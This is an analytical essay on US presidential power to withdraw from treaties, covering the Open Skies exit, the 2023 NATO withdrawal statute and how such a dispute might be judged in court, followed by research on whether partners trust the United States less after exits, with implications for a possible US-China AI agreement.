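President Eisenhower proposed in 1955 that the superpowers let unarmed aircraft observe each other's territory. The Open Skies Treaty, based on that idea, took effect only in 2002, when satellites could already do much of this observation. By 2020 it had 34 members, and any of them could leave on six months' notice.

Some American officials wanted to leave the Open Skies Treaty, according to the Office of Legal Counsel's *Congressionally Mandated Notice Period for Withdrawing from the Open Skies Treaty* (2020). Russia had restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near its border with Georgia, and these officials thought Russia learned more from the flights than the United States did. Some members of Congress valued the treaty because it reassured European allies. The House Armed Services Committee proposed barring the Pentagon from spending money on a withdrawal, with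 exceptions, but Congress required only a delay.

Section 1234 of the defence act for 2020 required the secretaries of state and defence to notify Congress at least 120 days before telling the treaty's depositaries that the United States was leaving. They had to confirm that withdrawal was in the interest of national security and that they had consulted the other members. The section did not require a vote in Congress. Trump signed the act in December 2019 but said in a signing statement that he would follow section 1234 only where this was feasible and consistent with his "exclusive constitutional authorities".

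*United States Gives Notice of Withdrawal from Treaty on Open Skies* (2020) records that Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced the exit on 21 May 2020 as a response to Russian violations. The next day, the two secretaries notified Congress and the government gave formal notice under the treaty. The secretaries confirmed both points that section 1234 required but refused to wait another 120 days, saying the delay would harm national security. The chairmen of the House foreign affairs and armed services committees called this a "direct violation" of the law in a letter excerpted by the American Society of International Law. Congress took no formal action and nobody sued. The United States left the treaty on 22 November 2020.

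Skipping the wait may have decided the outcome. If the 120 days had started on 22 May, formal notice could not have gone out before 19 September, and the exit would have taken effect in March 2021. President Biden, who took office that January, could have cancelled it by letter before then.

### OLC's claim of exclusive power

Before the notice went out, OLC had advised the White House that the president could ignore the waiting period. It set out its reasons in September 2020.

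The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) first considered whom Section 1234 bound. The section placed the duty on the two secretaries, so it might not have bound the president. OLC rejected that reading because a president must see that subordinates obey the law. It read the section as requiring the president to wait, extending a six-month withdrawal to ten months.

OLC then argued that the Constitution gives the president alone the executive power and the conduct of diplomacy. Even after the Senate consents to a treaty, the president decides whether to ratify it. The country exercises its right under a withdrawal clause by sending a formal message to other governments. OLC concluded that the president decides whether and when to withdraw, and that Congress may not delay the withdrawal.

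OLC then argued that Congress had no competing power of its own. It accepted that Congress has large powers over war, trade, immigration and foreign aid, but said that section 1234 regulated when the president could speak to other governments, which fell under none of those powers.

OLC also relied on history. Presidents had sometimes left treaties at Congress's request, but OLC knew of no treaty that Congress had kept in force against a president's wishes. It found no earlier law that tried to prevent or delay a withdrawal, and it noted that the Supreme Court has recently been suspicious of new arrangements between the branches.

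The argument about Congress's powers was fairly strong against section 1234, which concerned only notice. It is weaker for a military alliance, because Congress declares war, funds the armed forces and makes rules for them. The argument from history is also weaker than it looks, because Congress had never succeeded in keeping a treaty in force against a president's wishes only because it had never tried.

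The Congressional Research Service believes this was the first time the executive branch publicly claimed that Congress could not restrict withdrawal. Presidents had usually argued only that they could leave while Congress was silent. But in November 1979, while the Taiwan case was in the courts, OLC had already told the secretary of state that even an act of Congress could not require Senate approval for leaving SALT II, a proposed arms treaty with the Soviet Union. In 1988 it wrote that the power to end treaties was "vested exclusively in the President". The Justice Department also made the claim in a letter to a House chairman in November 2019, ten months before the opinion.

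The 2020 opinion was therefore the first full public defence of an old position, and the Open Skies exit was apparently the first time a president used that position to override a law. The dates matter because presidents rely heavily on past practice, and Congress can hardly have accepted a claim that the executive branch made mostly in internal memos.

### What the NATO withdrawal statute does

*Congressional and Supreme Court Restraints on Treaty Termination* (2023) notes that the defence act containing the Open Skies law also prohibited using funds to leave NATO. The much stronger ban of 2023 came from Senator Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat, and Marco Rubio, then a Republican senator from Florida. Biden signed it that December as section 1250A of the defence act for 2024. The text is in *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse* of the U.S. Code.

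Under the statute, a president may not "suspend, terminate, denounce, or withdraw" from NATO's founding treaty without approval. These are legal terms for different ways of ending or pausing treaty obligations, and "denounce" is the treaty's own term for giving notice. The statute takes their meanings from the Vienna Convention, so a president could not avoid the ban by calling an exit something else.

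Approval to leave NATO requires either the consent of two thirds of the senators present or an act of Congress. The Reuters explainer *Can Trump pull the US out of NATO?* (Zengerle, 2026) mentions only the Senate vote, but an act would probably be easier to get. An act needs simple majorities in both houses and the signature of a president who already wants to leave. Opponents in the Senate can usually force its supporters to find 60 votes, but consent would take 67 if all 100 senators were present. A Senate bill reproduced by Congress.wiki would, as an act, order the president to give notice within 30 days. The bill declares that it satisfies section 1250A, so at least one opponent of NATO membership has treated the statute as something to comply with.

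The NATO law bars the use of money from any act of Congress to support, "directly or indirectly", an official's decision to leave NATO without approval. A letter of withdrawal costs almost nothing, so the ban could not physically stop a president from sending one. Its value is mainly legal, because it brings Congress's control of spending into the dispute and gives each chamber a stronger claim to sue.

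**Consultation and notice.** The president must consult the foreign affairs committees of both houses and notify them in writing of "any deliberation or decision" to leave NATO. Read literally, that phrase requires notice even when the president is only considering withdrawal. Notice must come as soon as possible and at least 180 days before the president acts.

The treaty requires another year's notice to its members, so a lawful exit would take almost eighteen months, which still fits within one term. A president who won approval and notified the committees on 20 January 2029 could complete the withdrawal by 19 July 2030. Participants in the July 2026 session summarised by Brookings doubted that the executive branch would respect the 180-day notice period, given what happened with Open Skies.

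**Other treaties.** Section 1250A also provides that nothing in it implies that presidents may withdraw from other Senate-approved treaties on their own. OLC's NAFTA opinion had reasoned that Congress knew how to reserve a role in withdrawal when it wanted one, so silence elsewhere meant permission. The provision prevents the NATO ban from being used to support that inference. It leaves the dispute over unilateral withdrawal open but does not extend the ban to any other treaty.

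### The missing lawsuit clause

The version the Senate first passed would also have authorised a lawsuit on Congress's behalf if a president broke the law. The negotiators who wrote the final text removed this provision, apparently at the House's request. The final law therefore lacks the commitment to court action that Anderson, a lawyer who first proposed the ban, had wanted Congress to make before anyone knew which president or party would be involved (Anderson, 2024, *What Congress Has Done—and What It Still Needs to Do—to Protect NATO*).

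Without the clause, members must vote on whether to sue after the president has acted. By then the president's party may control one or both houses, and its members would have to vote to sue their own leader. A promise in 2023 to sue would have avoided that vote. It might also have deterred a president from trying to withdraw, because the president would have known that a lawsuit was coming.

Congress could still close the gap by authorising a suit in advance, which does not need the president's signature. But the House would have to renew its authorisation every two years, when a new Congress begins, and no clause could guarantee that judges would find standing.

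### How a court would judge the ban

Judges would probably start with *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the 1952 case in which the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills. Courts now use Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion as the standard test, under which a president's power depends on what Congress has done.

| What Congress has done | The president's power | Examples |
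|---|---|---|
| Approved the action | At its strongest | Polk's notice to Britain over Oregon, 1846 |
| Neither approved nor forbidden it | Uncertain, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight" | Leaving the ABM Treaty and the UN climate convention |
| Forbidden it | At its "lowest ebb"; the president wins only if Congress has no power over the matter | Skipping the Open Skies wait; leaving NATO without approval |

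The Court later added that real cases fall along a spectrum between these positions. Still, an unapproved exit from NATO would clearly fall at the bottom of the table. Most of the usual arguments for a presidential withdrawal power show only that a president may leave a treaty when Congress is silent. To leave NATO in defiance of the statute, a president would have to show that the Constitution bars Congress from interfering.

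The Court has apparently accepted a claim like that in a foreign policy case only once, in *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), its second ruling in the dispute over passports for Americans born in Jerusalem. The justices held that the president alone decides which foreign governments to recognise, and that Congress could not make the State Department contradict that decision on a passport. They inferred the power mainly from the president's role in receiving ambassadors, the country's need to speak with one voice, and the history of recognition.

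#### The president's best case

The Court has found that the president has exclusive power to recognise governments and to dismiss many officials, although the Constitution mentions neither power. The government would therefore argue that the Constitution's silence about leaving treaties does not prevent the president from having exclusive power over that too. It would add that conflicting messages from Washington about whether the country is in an alliance would be at least as damaging as conflicting messages about Jerusalem.

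*Zivotofsky*'s reading of history also helps the president. Earlier presidents had sometimes consulted Congress about recognition, but the justices regarded this as voluntary cooperation, not proof of a shared power. They found it significant that Congress had never before passed a law contradicting a president's formal decision on recognition. Until very recently, the same was true of treaty withdrawal.

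The government could also cite *Trump v. United States*, the case on presidents' immunity from prosecution, in which the Court wrote broadly about core powers that Congress cannot restrict. None of this is a precedent on treaties, but it gives a sympathetic judge considerable support for ruling in the president's favor.

#### Congress's best case

The Constitution requires the president to get the consent of two thirds of the Senate to join a treaty, but it gives legislators no such role in recognition. It would therefore be surprising if they had no power at all over withdrawal. The justices in *Zivotofsky* also rejected the government's broader claim to exclusive control of diplomacy, writing that the executive is not free from Congress's ordinary checks "merely because foreign affairs are at issue".

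Nineteenth-century practice also suggests that presidents deferred to Congress out of more than politeness. After Congress voted on the Oregon treaty in 1846, Secretary of State James Buchanan told the American envoy in London that the president had a "duty to conform". In 1986, the Reagan administration objected to a law ordering it to end an air services agreement with South Africa, but still obeyed. If Congress can order a president to leave an agreement, it can arguably also order a president to stay in one.

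Jack Goldsmith, a former OLC lawyer, develops this argument in *Can Trump Defy Congress and Pull Out of the North Atlantic Treaty?*, an Executive Functions article written shortly before Trump returned to office. He points out that OLC never discussed the Necessary and Proper Clause, which lets Congress pass laws to carry out all the federal government's constitutional powers, including the power to make treaties. He also doubts that the Court would treat a century of presidential withdrawals, made while Congress was silent, as giving presidents a power that Congress cannot regulate by statute.

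When Biden signed the defence act, he listed constitutional objections to several sections, but not to the NATO ban. According to Brookings, his administration had debated whether to question the ban and chose to say nothing. Congress's lawyers could describe that silence as acceptance, although the administration never withdrew OLC's 2020 opinion.

They can also cite a more recent victory, *Learning Resources v. Trump*, in which a toy company challenged tariffs that Trump had imposed under an emergency-powers law. Participants in the Brookings session valued the case because the president lost on a foreign affairs matter and the Court recognised a power that belongs to Congress alone. They thought it might help protect agreements on trade, tariffs and defence. It helps with NATO only indirectly, because the Constitution expressly gives Congress the power to impose tariffs but doesn't expressly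 give anyone the power to end treaties.

On balance, Congress has the stronger argument, because a president defying a statute needs a clear constitutional basis for acting alone, and the basis OLC offers is mostly inference. But Congress's argument is not much stronger, and the Court's conservative majority has often sided with Trump. A ruling that the power to withdraw belongs exclusively to the president would defeat every similar law, including any that Congress might later pass for an AI treaty.

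Goldsmith thought the president would "probably get away with it," because OLC would approve the exit and there was a good chance that courts would stay out. He could predict this and still think OLC was wrong on the law.

### The threats of 2026

Trump had complained about NATO for years, but he explicitly threatened to leave during the war with Iran, after European members refused to send ships to help reopen the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for oil tankers. On 31 March 2026 Rubio, by then both secretary of state and national security adviser, said Washington would have to re-examine its relations with the alliance he had once tried to protect. The next day Trump told Reuters that he was "absolutely" considering leaving. Many people expected him to announce an exit in an address to the nation that night, but he did not, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NATO Is Marking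 Its Seventy-Seventh Anniversary. Will It Be Its Last?* (2026).

The administration kept up its pressure on NATO without taking a formal step to withdraw. On 18 June, Scripps News' *Hegseth's Brussels broadside* (2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had begun a six-month review of American forces in Europe, which should finish around mid-December. Less than a week before the July summit in Ankara, Trump said it would be "ridiculous" to continue a "one sided" relationship with NATO (CBS News' *Trump says U.S. maintaining current support levels for NATO would be "ridiculous"*).

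By early October the tone was calmer. Raufoglu (2026) reported in *As Russia Tests Western Alliance, US Lawmakers Push ‘NATO Shield’ Bill* that senior officials said Washington had "no plans" to concentrate on leaving. They also repeated a warning that the United States would "re-evaluate" relations with members that denied it bases or airspace. No notice of withdrawal has been reported since, and the United States remains a member. The statute may have helped, as may Republican support for NATO in Congress or Trump's habit of using threats to bargain, but nobody outside the White House can really tell.

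On 24 September Jimmy Panetta, a Democrat, and Joe Wilson, a Republican, introduced the NATO Shield Act in the House to add more protection against withdrawal. Part of the bill repeats the 2023 law, including the need for Congress's approval and the bar on funds. The new parts would require a president to consult Congress within 72 hours of considering an exit and to report on its legal basis and likely consequences. Any step towards leaving would lapse after 30 days unless Congress approved it, and courts would hear challenges faster.

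The bill treats leaving NATO as a decision about war. That could matter more in court than the deadlines do, because it ties the ban to a power the Constitution plainly gives Congress. OLC objected that the Open Skies law lacked such a tie.

### Could other members reject an unlawful exit?

If a president gave notice of withdrawal in defiance of the statute, other governments would have to decide whether to accept it, and they would have little law to support a refusal. The closest rule is Article 46 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which covers joining a treaty rather than leaving one. It lets a country disown its consent to a treaty if that consent breached its own law on who can make treaties. The domestic rule must be of fundamental importance, and the breach must have been "manifest", meaning obvious to any government acting normally and in good faith.

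Allies would have to read Article 46 far more broadly than its text to use it against a US exit from NATO. It covers consent to a treaty, not withdrawal, and it lets a country disavow its own act without giving its partners the same right. The breach of US law also wouldn't be obvious to foreigners while OLC was calling the exit lawful. A US court judgment would mostly solve that last problem, but participants in the Brookings session still considered the standard very hard to meet.

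The closest test of this idea involves the World Health Organization. When Congress authorised membership in 1948, it required the United States to give a year's notice before leaving and to pay in full what it owed for the organisation's current financial year. Both Trump administrations respected the notice period.

The payment condition has not kept the United States in the WHO. The administration treated the second withdrawal as complete in January 2026, although the United States still owed dues. The WHO objected to the exit on that ground, as the Brookings participants noted, but American money and staff have not returned.

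Presidents respected a year's notice to the WHO but not 120 days' notice to Congress over Open Skies, probably because the year had become part of the international terms of US membership, while the Open Skies wait existed only in American law and no outside official had any reason to apply it.

An organisation's refusal to recognise an exit could still help a later president. Some participants advised a future administration to declare that the country had never left, and to avoid the word "rejoin", which might concede that the exit was valid. They suggested that a new president could do this on the first day, supported by a new OLC opinion. In a loose precedent, Indonesia announced in 1965 that it was leaving the United Nations and returned the next year, and the UN treated the gap as an absence rather than a withdrawal.

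### Staying in and doing less

The statute's main weakness is that it protects only membership, while NATO's value depends on what members do, which the treaty largely leaves to each government. Under Article 5, an armed attack on one member counts as an attack on all, but each member then takes only "such action as it deems necessary", which need not include force. The Congressional Research Service's *The North Atlantic Treaty* (2025) traces this wording partly to senators in 1949 who wanted Congress to keep a say in whether the country went to war. The wording now gives a reluctant president wide discretion over how to respond.

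An administration could leave senior posts empty, skip exercises, block joint decisions or bring troops home, and argue that it was still honouring the treaty. The statute forbids a president to "suspend" the treaty, but under the Vienna Convention suspension is a formal, temporary release from obligations, so declining to do things the treaty never strictly required is probably not suspension. Even if it were, judges would be very reluctant to tell a commander in chief where to send soldiers.

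Allied governments seem to understand this. One participant in the Brookings session, who had just spoken with officials in Europe, reported that they worried less about formal withdrawal than about Washington making NATO unworkable from inside. The Council on Foreign Relations' *In Ankara, Europe Faces an Accelerating U.S. Decoupling From NATO* described such a pullback in June 2026. Some later reports mentioned plans to remove as many as 40,000 troops from Europe. The administration called those reports incorrect, saying it had no final plan. Max Bergmann, a former State Department official quoted by Zengerle, doubted that Congress could do much to restrain a president and military who were not committed to European security.

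Congress can still pay for forces and bases in Europe, restrict money for removing them, and refuse to confirm nominees. It can also replace some of what a lost treaty provided. After Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan, Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979, which provides for continued sales of defensive weapons to the island. But the Act does not commit the United States to fight for Taiwan, and Congress cannot make others believe that a president would honour such a commitment.

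Neither the 2023 statute nor the NATO Shield Act would cover an AI agreement, and the United States has no binding AI agreement in force. If it joined one, Congress would need to pass a separate law to forbid withdrawal. That law's effect would depend partly on how precise the agreement was. If the agreement set a fixed limit on training AI models, a government that let its companies exceed it would be in breach, and its partners could measure by how much. If the agreement only required each government to take whatever steps it considered necessary, a president would have as much discretion as under Article 5.

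## Do partners trust the United States less after it withdraws?

Governments probably trust the United States a little less after it leaves an agreement they share, but they seldom stop making new ones with it. The best statistical evidence covers exits by all countries, not just the United States. Schmidt (2023) found in *Damaged Relations* that the remaining members of a treaty later joined about 8 percent fewer treaties with the country that had left, while countries outside the treaty did not. There is much less evidence about AI. Chinese officials have accused Washington of breaking its word over AI chips, but their public complaints, and those of Chinese scholars, are mostly about export controls and sanctions rather than what the next president might do.

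### The commitment problem

A government that makes an agreement with the United States often has to spend money or make concessions before it receives the benefits. The next president can end those benefits and will not compensate the government for what it spent or gave up. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. The current president may intend to stay in the agreement, and both countries may gain if the United States does stay, but no president can guarantee what a successor will do.

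Suppose Washington asks a partner to spend $9 billion now on fitting its data centres with monitoring equipment. In return the partner gets safety benefits that it values at $1 billion a year while the United States stays in. The example rests on these assumptions:

- The agreement runs for twelve years, and the White House changes hands every four.
- The United States stays for the first four years. At each of the two later changes of administration there is the same chance, *p*, that it leaves at once, and it never comes back.
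- After an exit the partner gets nothing more and cannot recover its money.
- The partner values a benefit in year twelve as much as one today.

The most the partner should pay, in billions of dollars, is then 4 + 4(1 − *p*) + 4(1 − *p*)².

| Chance of exit at each change | First term | Second term | Third term | Most the partner should pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| 10% | 4 | 3.6 | 3.24 | 10.84 |
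| 25% | 4 | 3 | 2.25 | 9.25 |
| 50% | 4 | 2 | 1 | 7 |

The partner barely accepts at 25 percent and breaks even at roughly 28 percent. Above that, it will refuse or offer less than $9 billion.

These figures can change a good deal under different assumptions. If the chance of exit is 50 percent at each of the two changes, there is a 75 percent chance that the United States leaves at one of them. A one-year notice period would give the partner an extra year of benefits after any exit, raising the $7 billion to $7.75 billion. But an exit might also leave the partner worse off than if it had never signed, for instance because its own AI developers had slowed down and American ones then raced ahead. If that would cost it $3 billion, the $7 billion would fall to $4.75 billion.

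Here the partner only has to forecast American politics. It doesn't need to feel betrayed, or even to have seen the United States withdraw before. A past exit matters if it leads the partner to raise its estimate of *p*, and scholars disagree about when a partner should do so.

### Whose reputation suffers?

Partners may attach a reputation to the country, so that a president who likes international agreements still inherits the record of one who did not, or to the leader, in which case it largely disappears when that leader leaves office. They might instead judge the two parties separately, or judge by type of agreement, so that leaving a climate treaty would do little to reduce trust in US arms control commitments. Some sceptics doubt that past promises matter much, and think governments look mainly at the other side's present interests and power.

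Most scholars have assumed that reputation belongs to the country rather than its leader. In a sample of prominent works that Renshon, Dafoe and Huth reviewed for *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics*, 69 percent took that view and 21 percent attributed reputation to the leader. They then tested the assumption on 1,804 Americans recruited online in 2014. Participants read about a territorial dispute between two invented countries and estimated the chance that one of them would stand firm. Learning that it had stood firm in earlier disputes raised the estimate from 35 to 80 percent.

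Past behaviour made a difference of 35 points even when a different leader had been in charge at the time. Having the same leader in both periods added 24 points if that leader had complete control of foreign policy, and 16 points if the leader had very little. A second experiment, about a crisis between the United States and Iran, produced a similar pattern, though the leader mattered less. Both experiments concerned resolve in a confrontation, which differs from keeping a treaty, and the participants were ordinary Americans rather than foreign officials.

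Still, the result suggests that people blame whoever had the power to decide. American presidents now usually withdraw from agreements without Congress, so on this theory a withdrawal should damage the president's reputation more than if Congress had voted for it. That may not help a partner much, because it has to worry about what an unknown successor will do.

The idea that reputation belongs to a party has the same problem. A government could trust one American party completely and still refuse a twelve-year bargain, since the other party will probably win an election in that time. President Biden told Congress in April 2021 that foreign leaders kept saying to him, "We see America is back, but for how long?" *America Is Back—but for How Long?* (Myrick, 2021), by the Duke University political scientist Rachel Myrick, starts from that remark. In a later interview, *Five Questions on Polarization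 and International Politics* (Myrick, 2026), she described how the problem reinforces itself. Polarisation makes a two-thirds Senate vote very hard to get, so presidents turn to executive agreements and political commitments, which are easier to leave, and the country looks less reliable as a result.

### What happened after 222 exits

In the conference draft of *Damaged Relations*, Averell Schmidt tested these ideas using UN records from 1945 to 2010, which cover 2,579 multilateral treaties. Countries joined these treaties 74,255 times and withdrew unilaterally 572 times. Because one exit can prompt others, Schmidt concentrated on the 222 cases in which a country was the first to withdraw from a treaty.

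For each exit, Schmidt counted how many of the departing country's existing treaties other countries joined each year. Schmidt then compared members of the abandoned treaty with similar countries outside it, before and after the announcement. Over the seven years from the exit, members joined 7.9 percent fewer of these treaties relative to the outsiders. For an average treaty with 25 members, that means about 339 ratifications instead of 368.

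Countries outside the treaty did not change their behaviour. This is hard to explain with the usual theory of reputation, because withdrawal is public and outsiders learn the same thing about the departing country as members do. Schmidt argues that members react because the country broke a promise made to them and because they suffer harm as a result. The effect on members was larger when a major power left and when the treaty had at least twenty members. Exits from economic and security treaties also reduced cooperation on other subjects.

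A new leader in the departing country made little difference on average, which fits the view that reputation belongs to the country rather than its leader. France was an exception. After President de Gaulle announced in 1966 that France would leave the NATO agreement on stationing forces, its allies joined fewer treaties with it until he died in 1970. By 1972 they were joining as many as before. The Soviet ambassador in Paris, meanwhile, said Moscow would gladly sign an alliance or non-aggression treaty with France.

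If Schmidt is right, a country's trust in the United States should depend more on its own experience of American withdrawals than on Washington's general record. China was a participant in the Iran nuclear deal and is a party to the Paris Agreement, two of the best-known agreements the United States has left. It had no part in the ABM or Open Skies treaties. The theory would suggest that the first two exits affected China's trust more, but nobody seems to have measured whether they made China less willing to sign agreements.

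#### Did the exits cause the drop?

Countries often leave treaties when cooperation is already failing, so an exit may be a symptom of the decline rather than its cause. Schmidt tested for this by treating each exit as if it had happened two years earlier. If relations had already been getting worse, members should have begun to pull back before the real announcement, and in the main analysis they had not. But the results for environmental and human rights treaties did show signs of an earlier decline in economic and security cooperation.

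This check works less well if a new government changes many policies at once. A government that leaves a treaty, raises tariffs and quarrels with its allies in the same year would have lost some cooperation even if it had stayed in the treaty. Comparing members with outsiders removes the problem only if the government's other policies treated both groups alike. The effect of the American exits of 2025 would be very hard to separate from that of the tariffs introduced in the same months.

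Other features of the data probably make the effect look too small. The 222 cases include departures from treaties that hardly anyone cared about. The data also leave out countries that stop complying without formally withdrawing, which is closer to what happened to the US-UK technology deal. They include no political commitments, the form nearly all American promises on AI have taken. Only nine of the 222 exits were from security treaties, and the study excludes treaties between two countries. An AI agreement between Washington and Beijing would therefore lie well outside what Schmidt studied.

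Partners may also see an exit as a bargaining move. United Nations University (2026) cites a book in which Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas treat leaving an international organisation as a way to negotiate changes to it, though one that hurts the country leaving. A partner that sees an exit this way might expect the country to return once it gets the changes it wants, and would have less reason to raise its estimate of *p*.

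### What foreign publics and officials think

Researchers can use surveys to study agreements that governments have not yet made, which treaty records do not cover. Myrick (2022) surveyed 2,008 adults in the United Kingdom in October 2018 for *The reputational consequences of polarization for American foreign policy*. Some first read that Republicans and Democrats increasingly disagree about policy, others read that they increasingly dislike each other, and a control group read neither.

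Reading about policy disagreement made people less keen on future agreements with the United States (by 0.18 on a seven-point scale) and less confident that it would be a reliable partner (by 0.22). It had no clear effect on whether they thought the United States would keep its existing commitments. Reading about mutual dislike had no clear effect on any of these measures. The differences are small, but they fit the commitment problem, which predicts that partners should care more about swings in policy than about mutual dislike.

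Webley-Brown and Sukin (2025), in *Divisions at Home, Broken Promises Abroad?*, ran a larger experiment in August 2024 with 6,009 people in Australia, Britain, India, Israel and the United States. Each person read about an imaginary American government in 2028 and rated it. Describing the public as highly polarised lowered the share with a favourable view by 17.6 percentage points, and describing the president as very partisan lowered it by 14.6. The president's party had little effect. These results give little support to the idea that foreigners distrust only one American party, although a favourable opinion is a rough measure of trust in a treaty.

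People also liked divided government less, by 8.7 points, and many expected it to be slow or ineffective. A Congress controlled by the other party might make it harder for a president to abandon an agreement, but respondents apparently gave this little weight.

Polls in Iran come closer to measuring the reaction to a real exit. In January 2018, four months before President Trump left the nuclear deal, 67 percent of Iranians already said the experience had shown that concessions were not worthwhile, because other powers could not be counted on to honour their side, according to Good Authority, a political science site. In December 2018, seven months after the exit, 72 percent said so. Much of the trust had gone before the formal withdrawal, because Trump had been threatening to leave and many Iranians had been disappointed by the deal's economic results.

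Iranians' trust in the United States did not return quickly under a new president. USIP's *Poll* reports that in a survey begun in late August 2021, nearly two thirds of Iranians thought Washington would probably not meet its obligations even if it rejoined the nuclear deal. In another survey that year, described by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, 88 percent wanted the United States back in full compliance before Iran acted. Such distrust need not end negotiations, but it makes each side want the other to act first.

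Experiments with officials are rarer. Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and Victor (2015), in *How The Prospect of Non-Compliance Affects Elite Preferences for International Cooperation*, questioned 95 American policy specialists with an average of 22 years' experience. The specialists were less willing to join a trade agreement if there was a 50 percent chance that *their own* country would later break it, and adding formal penalties made no difference. This suggests that some ambitious agreements are never proposed because experienced Americans do not like making promises that they expect their country to break. The study does not show how foreign officials react to American unreliability.

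### Rivals that signed again

Some critics go further than this evidence. A contributor to Just Security argued that withdrawals reinforce the message that the United States is "an unreliable partner" and will make future treaties harder to negotiate. If that meant rivals would stop signing, it would be wrong:

- Russia signed the Moscow Treaty in May 2002, five months after President Bush gave notice on the ABM Treaty.
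- North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, signed a joint statement with Trump in Singapore in June 2018, five weeks after Trump left the Iran deal.
- Russia agreed in early 2021 to extend New START for five years. The United States had left the Open Skies Treaty less than three months before, and a treaty banning intermediate-range missiles in 2019.
- Iran itself signed the Islamabad memorandum in June 2026.

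These governments signed because they wanted something only the United States could give, such as limits on US weapons or relief from pressure. But they also stood to lose rather little if it withdrew. Kim promised to work towards denuclearisation without a timetable or inspections. The New START extension kept limits that both sides already met.

Distrust may partly explain those modest terms in the Korean case, but it is a poor explanation for the Moscow Treaty, where Washington wanted looser terms and Russia did not. A government that has just watched the United States leave one agreement may want the next one to be *more* binding. The cases show that some governments will still deal with Washington after an exit. They are also consistent with partners asking for more protection or offering less in advance, though four cases cannot show how much less.

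### What China has said and done about AI

China's clearest accusation of US bad faith involving AI arose from a trade dispute. In May 2025, China and the United States agreed in Geneva to cut tariffs. On 2 June, China's commerce ministry said the United States had undermined that agreement by issuing guidance on AI chip export controls, halting sales of chip design software and announcing that it would revoke Chinese students' visas (Xinhua's *U.S. seriously undermines consensus reached during talks in Geneva* (2025)). In a statement quoted by Fortune (2025), the ministry said these practices "seriously violate the consensus."

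Zhong (2025), in *MOC*, reported that the ministry was answering an American charge that China had broken the same agreement. The ministry accused a president of undermining a deal that his own officials had made three weeks earlier, so its complaint also had nothing to do with elections. Even a promise that only one administration has to keep can fail if another department tightens export controls in the meantime.

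A year later, Trump and Xi agreed to start talks on AI. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises views that several Chinese scholars published around that time. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called a sweeping framework unrealistic and preferred narrow subjects, such as comparing safety tests and reporting incidents. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wanted both sides to share information equally and said China would not accept rules the United States had defined alone. Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, suggested extending the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons to other nuclear powers and taking it to the UN.

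In those summaries, none of the scholars mentioned that a later president might withdraw. Narrow subjects and equal exchanges would limit China's losses if one did, and a promise involving several nuclear powers might outlast a US withdrawal. But the scholars gave other reasons for these proposals, so it is only an inference that they were meant to protect against withdrawal.

In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, published in September 2026, Xiao wrote that Washington says it wants to discuss shared risks while it expands sanctions and export controls and treats Chinese AI as a strategic threat. Xiao asked both governments to avoid new restrictions just before a meeting, and also criticised Beijing for not setting out a clear agenda of its own.

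One contributor to a collection of essays on US-China relations by the National Committee on American Foreign Policy, a New York think tank, comes closest to stating the commitment problem. The contributor warned against "big, flashy deals" that could leave the relationship more precarious under the next administration (NCAFP 2026). The warning was about the relationship as a whole, not AI in particular.

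Chinese writers may say little about changes of president because they expect much the same treatment from either party. The Biden administration imposed sweeping controls on AI chips in 2022, and the Trump administration kept many of them. Myrick notes that investing in technological competitiveness against rival powers still has strong bipartisan support in Congress. If Beijing expects both parties to keep competing, it may already doubt an American promise to restrain AI when the promise is made, and the next election would add only a little to that doubt.

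China has reduced its dependence on American goodwill. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the global South. It also launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which some people in Washington saw as a response to Pax Silica. Asia Times reported a consensus among Chinese commentators that more American controls would push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. China has commercial and political reasons for these steps, and would probably have taken most of them even if the United States had never left a treaty.

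Researchers have also kept a private channel open. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University began a dialogue on AI in 2019, funded by foundations rather than governments. It has run for twelve rounds and continued through two changes of American president, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. Its main product is a shared glossary of AI terms.

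### What allies have done

Allied governments have mostly cited overdependence on foreign technology, and seldom American treaty exits, as their reason for building their own AI capacity. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for very large computing centres. That August, in a joint trade statement with Washington, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips. European leaders were trying to build an alternative while planning to buy more from the United States, which is a sensible hedge but weak evidence of lost trust.

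Allies have also continued to sign agreements with the United States. Britain joined the San Francisco Declaration less than a year after the United States had suspended their technology deal. In terms of the worked example, a declaration that requires almost nothing of its members is worth joining even if the United States is likely to withdraw. Only a request for a much larger sacrifice, such as closing a national AI programme or relying entirely on American testing, would show how far these governments trust American promises on AI.

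### The worry in Washington

Many Americans think China is more likely than the United States to break an AI agreement. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026), published a week before the September summit, said in its headline that the two countries "each see the other as the problem."

Part of the American case rests on experience. In a trade deal of January 2020, China promised to buy an extra $200 billion of American goods and services over two years, but it fell far short. A Carnegie Endowment (2026) article by Scott Singer says that the Americans sent technical experts to the 2024 AI talks in Geneva to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy officials who wanted export controls lifted. Singer thought 2026 a much better time for talks, but argued that Washington should still reject any bargain that traded advanced chips for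 Chinese promises on safety. A dispute also arose in 2026 over whether Chinese firms had trained their models on the outputs of American ones without permission, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions.

It is reasonable to fear that China would secretly exceed a limit on training AI models, although none of this shows that it would, because it has never accepted such a limit. This fear differs from the fear of an American exit because a president normally announces a withdrawal, which lets the partner respond. A government that cheats tries to hide it, so the other side may keep honoring the agreement after it has stopped getting the benefits.

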